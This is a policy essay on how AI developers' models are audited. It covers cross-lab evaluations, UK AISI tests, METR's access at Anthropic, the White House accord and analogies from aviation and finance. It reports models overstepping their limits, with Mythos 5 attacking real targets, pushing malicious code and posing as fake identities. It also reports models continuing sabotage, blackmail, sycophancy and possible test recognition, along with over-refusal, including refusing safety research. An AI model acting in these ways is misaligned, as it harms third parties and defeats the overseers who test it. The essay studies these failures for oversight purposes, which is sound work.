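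Anthropic mostly tested what the models were inclined to do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes an auditing agent, built on a version of Claude, that held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model scored them, in nearly all cases without being told which model it was scoring. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs, sometimes after a flimsy excuse and often after none. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests, though it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was sycophantic, and in extreme cases models encouraged simulated users who showed signs of delusion.

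OpenAI (2025) asked partly different questions in its half of the exercise. It tested whether Claude would follow a software developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's training), invent facts or scheme. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret, but they were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions without web browsing, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

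Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using it in about 6% of transcripts. The software also could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions was biased against its own models, because its staff had written the prompts by looking for weaknesses in them, so Claude's good results were unsurprising. Several numbers are therefore less comparable than they look. In a fictional scenario that gave models a chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenario for those two models and warned against comparing their results with the others.

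The findings were also out of date when they appeared. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

### What a rival can find, and why it might not say so

The exercise did not immediately become a regular arrangement. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* relays an interview in which Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said such cooperation was becoming more important. But according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, following a dispute over its terms of use. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they took so much organising.

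In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, went much further. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted competitors to review every frontier model before its release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, in which each would promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would make the 2025 exercise more dependable, but it would cover only models already on sale, so it would not add the pre-release review Musk proposed.

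A rival's main advantage is experience. Its staff have trained models of the same size, seen them fail, and developed tests they have never published. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for whistleblowing, which OpenAI described as outside the areas it prioritised in its own testing. A rival can also run the same test on its own models to tell whether a strange result is specific to one product or a problem for the whole industry. Apart from the relaxed filters, though, a rival's access in 2025 was roughly that of a paying customer, and Anthropic could not use tests that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. A university or public institute with the same tests and enough money could have done much of this work.

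A competitor gains customers from a damning report, so it has reason to look hard for faults and also to exaggerate them. But when two companies test each other, each may hold back in the hope of similar treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which is fair to the company under test but also gives both companies a chance to soften their findings privately. Both have an interest in showing that the industry can manage without a regulator, and a serious fault in one company's model may also exist in the other's.

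Testing before release would also give a competitor an early look at an unfinished product and some influence over its release date. Competition authorities are already wary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations. A public body could reduce these risks by holding the results and deciding what to publish, but a body with the staff to judge the results might also be able to run the tests itself.

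### Checking a developer's models with its own software

Developers also shape audits they take no part in by making some of the tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing program that anyone can use or alter for free. The user describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test, inventing users, documents and software tools. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or flattery. This lets a small team test in days what would take human testers months.

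UK AISI has used Anthropic's program Petri to test Anthropic's own models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built on Petri to find out whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. In later tests, UK AISI placed models partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI therefore found fault with Anthropic's models even though it used the company's tool.

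This dependence is relatively mild, at the second step on the five-step scale. Petri's code is open to inspection and runs on Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI wrote. The institute could keep using its existing copy if Anthropic stopped maintaining Petri.

A flaw in a shared tool can still affect everyone who uses it. If Petri's auditor tends to invent situations that models recognise as tests, every organisation that relies on it will get results that make models look better behaved than they are. A developer can also train its models, deliberately or not, to do well on a test that everyone uses.

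A separate worry is that developers and outside evaluators often pick one of the developer's own models as the judge, though users can pick any model. Anthropic has checked whether Claude gives higher marks to a transcript when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, another part of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that an older model, Haiku 4.5, did so measurably, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. That is reassuring about favouritism, but the judge could still share a blind spot with the model being tested because the same company trained both. It would then fail to flag the behaviour whichever model it was told was responsible. Using judges from several companies, and having people read a sample of the transcripts, would help to find such cases.

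### Two investigations of one incident

In late July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that in 10 of 122 runs a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

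The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access open and had the developers' hacking safeguards switched off, and it had not reconsidered these choices as models became more capable. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible by permitted means. In 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried a forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The errors are only a partial explanation, because the model also overstepped in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

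On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. UK AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report behind UK AISI's account, and Anthropic's report is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

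| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Why did the model attack real people, and what are the wider lessons? | What does the behaviour reveal about Mythos 5's alignment? |
| **Evidence** | Simulated replays with altered information; the model's written reasoning; direct questions about whether the target was real | Records of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped; replays from one point in the worst run |
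| **Main finding** | Telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test did not lower the attack rate | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models |
| **Other companies' models** | Similar problems, including in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Outside the main inquiry |
| **Why newer models did better** | They may have recognised the test | Better training may have contributed |

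The two agree on what happened and that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared. The institute examined the model's justifications in more detail. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that its errors were always convenient, since it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. When researchers asked it separately, it often agreed that the attack would do harm, and then attacked anyway.

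A developer could dismiss bad behaviour in its tests by arguing that the model thought no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic could supply information that the institute lacked. It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but conceded that one of its AI monitors probably would not have, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. The concession is more persuasive because it counts against the company's own safeguards, while outsiders cannot easily check the claim that its internal systems would have caught the behaviour.

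The disagreement over the newer models has the largest consequences. If better training explains the improvement, Anthropic has partly fixed the problem, but if the models have only become better at spotting tests, the problem may reappear in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI could not rule out the second explanation. The institute also said that finding out what caused the model's behavior would take further experiments and more information about how Anthropic trained it, which only Anthropic can provide.

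Both investigators had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic made the model and UK AISI designed the test that let it loose. The institute planned an independent review by METR partly for this reason. But two reports from parties with different interests are much more useful than one, because readers can see where they conflict, and because the institute had the original records, so Anthropic could not have published the only account. This kind of check depends on the institute keeping its access. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release, a first for a major model, according to Fladgate.

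### Boeing's employees as certifiers

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record in other industries. Aviation is one of the best-documented examples. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has for decades let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. The FAA used to appoint these engineers at Boeing, and they reported to the agency. Under a programme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and its managers supervised them. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually worked under this programme, overseen by an FAA office of roughly 45 people.

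The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work.

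The House of Representatives' transportation committee published a longer investigation in September 2020. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported pressure of this kind. The committee also criticised the FAA, whose managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

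The engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA did, and some of them knew about the danger, but that knowledge did not reach anyone able to stop the aircraft. An AI company's safety testers are in a similar position when their managers want to release a model, and most of them have no regulator to tell. The FAA had at least delegated the work formally, under legal safety standards, and it could ground the fleet and take back the powers it had delegated.

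Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects, and those employees may speak to the FAA directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with them. It also limits the work on new safety-critical features that the FAA can delegate before it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about them.

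The reforms have not removed the pressure entirely. In February 2024, an expert group that the law created reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the delegated task of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

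## Outside auditors chosen, paid and admitted by developers

A developer can commission a third-party audit and still control most of its results, because the auditor sees only what the developer shows it and may want the developer's business again next year. Using outsiders therefore doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest that existed at Boeing, where the engineers who certified the 737 MAX worked for the company that wanted to sell it.

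How independent an audit is in practice depends on who selects the auditor, pays for the work, defines its scope, grants access, can edit the report and publishes it. A developer that selects and pays the auditor can avoid a strict one or stop paying. An auditor who checks only whether safeguards are switched on cannot report that they are too weak, and one with limited access may see a summary instead of the raw records. Even a thorough audit does the public little good if the developer can cut the worst findings or keep the report to itself. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share non-public information with outsiders usually do so under individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

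### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
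2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.

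The audit's scope is narrow. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A filter designed to catch half of all requests for help with a cyberattack would meet that standard if it caught half. The four commitments do not specify what the auditor may see. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the commitments do not require anyone to publish it.

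Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break public promises. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. According to the document, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

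The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is weaker for the board, as each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes.

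The companies must therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor hired early could criticise a weak draft, but one that helps to write the standards will later be judging its own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan notes, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait indefinitely for the report. From January, after the December deadline has passed, a journalist or legislator can at least ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and what the contract covers.

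### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is the non-profit whose estimate of Anthropic's progress came out days before the company said it had met its own research threshold. It is a much more independent auditor than the accord requires. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its work at Anthropic is the best available test of what an outsider can achieve when the developer still controls access and redactions.

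METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The most concrete evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

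These numbers are less certain than they look. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it used models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this came from informal polls on the office chat system, and faster individual work does not speed up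 the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic selected the auditor by inviting METR. It paid METR no fee but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. They neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

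Anthropic's strongest control was over the report's text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR published its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than they should.

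Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, because METR was studying the danger that AI research moves too quickly. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic, which profits from secrecy, decided how much secrecy safety required. Anthropic could have let a government institute or a second evaluator read the redacted passages in confidence and report publicly on whether they supported METR's conclusions.

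### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

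The August report is a more troubling case because Anthropic wrote two versions. In the public one, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

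The public sentence was literally consistent with the private estimate. But doubling was the figure in Anthropic's policy, so a reader would naturally have taken "not yet" to mean the company was some distance from doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

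Outsiders could not have found this discrepancy from the public report, which is a strong argument for giving auditors deep access. But outsiders learned of it only in November, about three months after Anthropic published the report. An auditor with a right to publish corrections promptly would have been more useful, especially because Anthropic may be making two years' progress in one year.

METR's rights have varied between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review entirely. Anthropic did not, and its comments led only to small changes that did not alter METR's conclusions.

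Anthropic announced more formal terms on 15 October. That week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The table compares them with the terms of METR's October review and its November assessment of research speed.

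| | What the evaluator sees | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's October review** | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
| **METR's November assessment** | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
| **Tier 1, including SecureBio** | Material for a narrow investigation | Must approve publication |
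| **Tier 2** | More information | No approval needed; can make redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| **Tier 3, including METR** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to tier 2 |

Under the third tier, six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and can make only narrowly defined redactions. If Anthropic keeps to these terms, METR's next report should be easier to check than the November one, which came from a separate project that had started earlier.

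Anthropic still decides who enters each tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic may simply be cautious about a new partner, but a harsh review might count against SecureBio when Anthropic decides whether to give it a larger role.

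### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on employees who can explain the records and point out what is missing from them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

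The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three also said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two sides may be describing the same conduct, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Whether that deserves dismissal depends on what the rule said, what the researcher disclosed and whether there was a permitted way to disclose it. Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

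Five days after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Their contract could also name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss. Those employees would then know what the company allowed, and the company would find it harder to punish them for a conversation it had authorised.

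### How much an audit can establish

Companies can use the phrase "independently audited" for both a week of tests and a year-long inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and checks more of it.

| Level | What the audit involves | Recommendation or status |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A time-limited audit, mostly of one system, that relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; a baseline for frontier AI generally |
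| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | Fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

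METR's November assessment is hard to assign to one level. METR saw far more private data than most outside assessors, but it studied only one question instead of the whole company and relied on data that Anthropic supplied. The accord is even harder to classify, because a company could satisfy it with an audit at any of these levels or with one too shallow for AAL-1.

The level also doesn't show whether the findings are still true. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor approves a model's safeguards in March and the developer replaces a filter in April, customers should not treat the March result as current. Periodic reviews could cover slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, while software would continuously monitor fast-changing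 ones.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The full report would go to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public could receive a version without sensitive details.

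Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, so they may benefit from a larger market for audits. Their scale puts the best current practice at the lowest of four levels, which at least stops assessors from overselling their work. They also concede an urgent need for other ways to pay auditors.

### What an honest report can cost the auditor

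An auditor paid by a developer can lose money by reporting a fault. Suppose the auditor earns $2 million a year from the developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, reporting it costs the auditor an expected $5 million in future fees (0.5 × $10 million).

The auditor could instead write a false report that omits the fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, and that this would cost the auditor $20 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $1 million (0.05 × $20 million), so the false report is $4 million cheaper than the honest one.

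A regulator could change the result by catching more false reports or punishing them more severely. With a $20 million penalty, it would need to catch more than 25% of them. If it caught only 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, and a small auditor might go bankrupt long before paying that in full. But if someone other than the developer assigned auditors to companies, an honest report would not affect the auditor's future fees, so even the original $1 million penalty would make a false report unprofitable on average.

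Real auditors also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly, and many would report the fault whatever the consequences for them. But the frontier market has very few clients. An auditor that loses one of the six companies in the accord loses a large share of its possible business, while an accountant who upsets one shop has thousands of others to work for. Developers pay METR no fees, but it needs access, and a developer that refuses to renew that access can end METR's inside work at that company.

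Credit ratings, which Nguyen and colleagues compared with industry-funded AI tests, offer evidence that payment affects an outsider's judgement. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

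The same payment system was in place before the 2008 financial crisis, when a few banks issued most of the complex securities built from home loans and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

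In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to the issuers of such securities. The final law left the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea but never adopted it, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers do under the accord. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

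Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They randomly put 233 factories under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. Under the new arrangement, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors whose figures more closely matched the engineers' figures earned more.

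The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old arrangement to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, more than honest measurements would have produced.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements during the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the choice of auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement; the incentives mattered too. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment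 in 2015.

The factories received random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The calculation above suggests that they reinforce one another, because assignment and central payment reduce what auditors lose by reporting honestly, while repeat measurements increase what they lose by lying.

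An AI regulator could copy some parts of this more easily than others. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as the engineers repeated the chimney measurements. It would be harder to repeat a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound, or that AI caused 80% of an acceleration. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the number of auditors needs to grow quickly. Central payment would be an easy place to start, since the six companies in the accord could pay into one fund and let an independent body hire the auditors.

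### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

American legislators have been considering a partly different solution, in which a government approves private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers or their products against set criteria. The idea draws on Hadfield's work on regulatory markets and on a similar proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation.

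*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes how far lawmakers have taken the IVO model. Connecticut has gone furthest, with an AI law enacted in spring 2026 that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general accredit private bodies to set standards, but it failed in the 2026 session.

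SB 813 and Connecticut's law both give certified developers an advantage in court. Suppose a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to take reasonable precautions. Under SB 813, a developer that met the private body's standards could have earned protection from such a claim. Under Connecticut's law, a certificate would only strengthen the developer's defence, so the hospital could still win.

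These benefits give developers a reason to volunteer for an audit, whereas the White House accord relies only on moral pressure. They also make a lenient auditor more valuable to developers. A developer facing a possible billion-dollar claim would pay a few million for a certificate that might defeat it, and the hospital would bear the loss if the certificate was wrong.

Government approval can keep out incompetent or plainly biased IVOs. It would offer more protection than SAFA's plan, which would leave the certification of auditors to a body founded by developers. But LawAI objects in an essay that developers would typically still choose and pay the IVO. With five approved bodies in Connecticut, a developer could first try the one known to be most lenient, and the other four would see that leniency attracts business. Licensing addresses this only if the state inspects the IVOs' work and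 withdraws approval from those that certify unsafe companies.

LawAI's essay instead proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An IVO collects its fee whether or not its certificate is right, but an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and believes there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It would need to charge $10 million a year to break even. If the true chance is 3%, the insurer would lose an average of $20 million a year at that price, so it has a good reason to inspect the developer's safeguards before setting one.

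Insurance works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 billion pays the same whether an accident costs $1 billion or $500 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the difference. Insurers also price car insurance using records of millions of past accidents, but they have no such record of epidemics started with an AI model's help. And developers would still choose their insurers, some of which might try to win business by charging too little and hope that no claim arrived for years.

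Compulsory insurance would also work badly alongside a liability shield like the one in SB 813. An insurer investigates a developer closely because it may have to pay the developer's victims. If a certificate prevented those victims from winning in court, the insurer would have much less to lose and could just check that the developer had one.

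## Developers as the source of statistics on AI and work

Statistical agencies would normally tell the public how many people use AI at work and how it affects their jobs. American officials now ask developers for some of this information. In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said the Labor Department had struck data-sharing deals with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He explained that "the government does not have the data".

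### What official surveys miss

The U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of them used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure depends heavily on who is counted. Using the same survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, but 32% when they gave more weight to firms with more employees. In a separate survey of individuals rather than firms, about 41% reported using generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

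Estimates of AI use also depend on how surveys word their questions. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found estimates of business use in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. The highest came from a survey of executives that also counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI.

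These surveys reveal little about which tasks people give to AI. The Census Bureau has included detailed questions in its longer annual survey, but not every year, and the answers are about two years old when they are published. The main monthly household survey has no questions about AI. Fewer people are also responding to surveys from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department agency that publishes the jobs figures. Developers, by contrast, have records of their customers' requests from as recently as the previous day.

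### One conversation in the Anthropic Economic Index

Since 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, which draws on samples of conversations with Claude. Editions before June 2026 each covered about a week, and the March edition used a million conversations from February. Since the June edition, Anthropic has sampled continuously, which captures seasonal work that a single week would miss. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic (2026).

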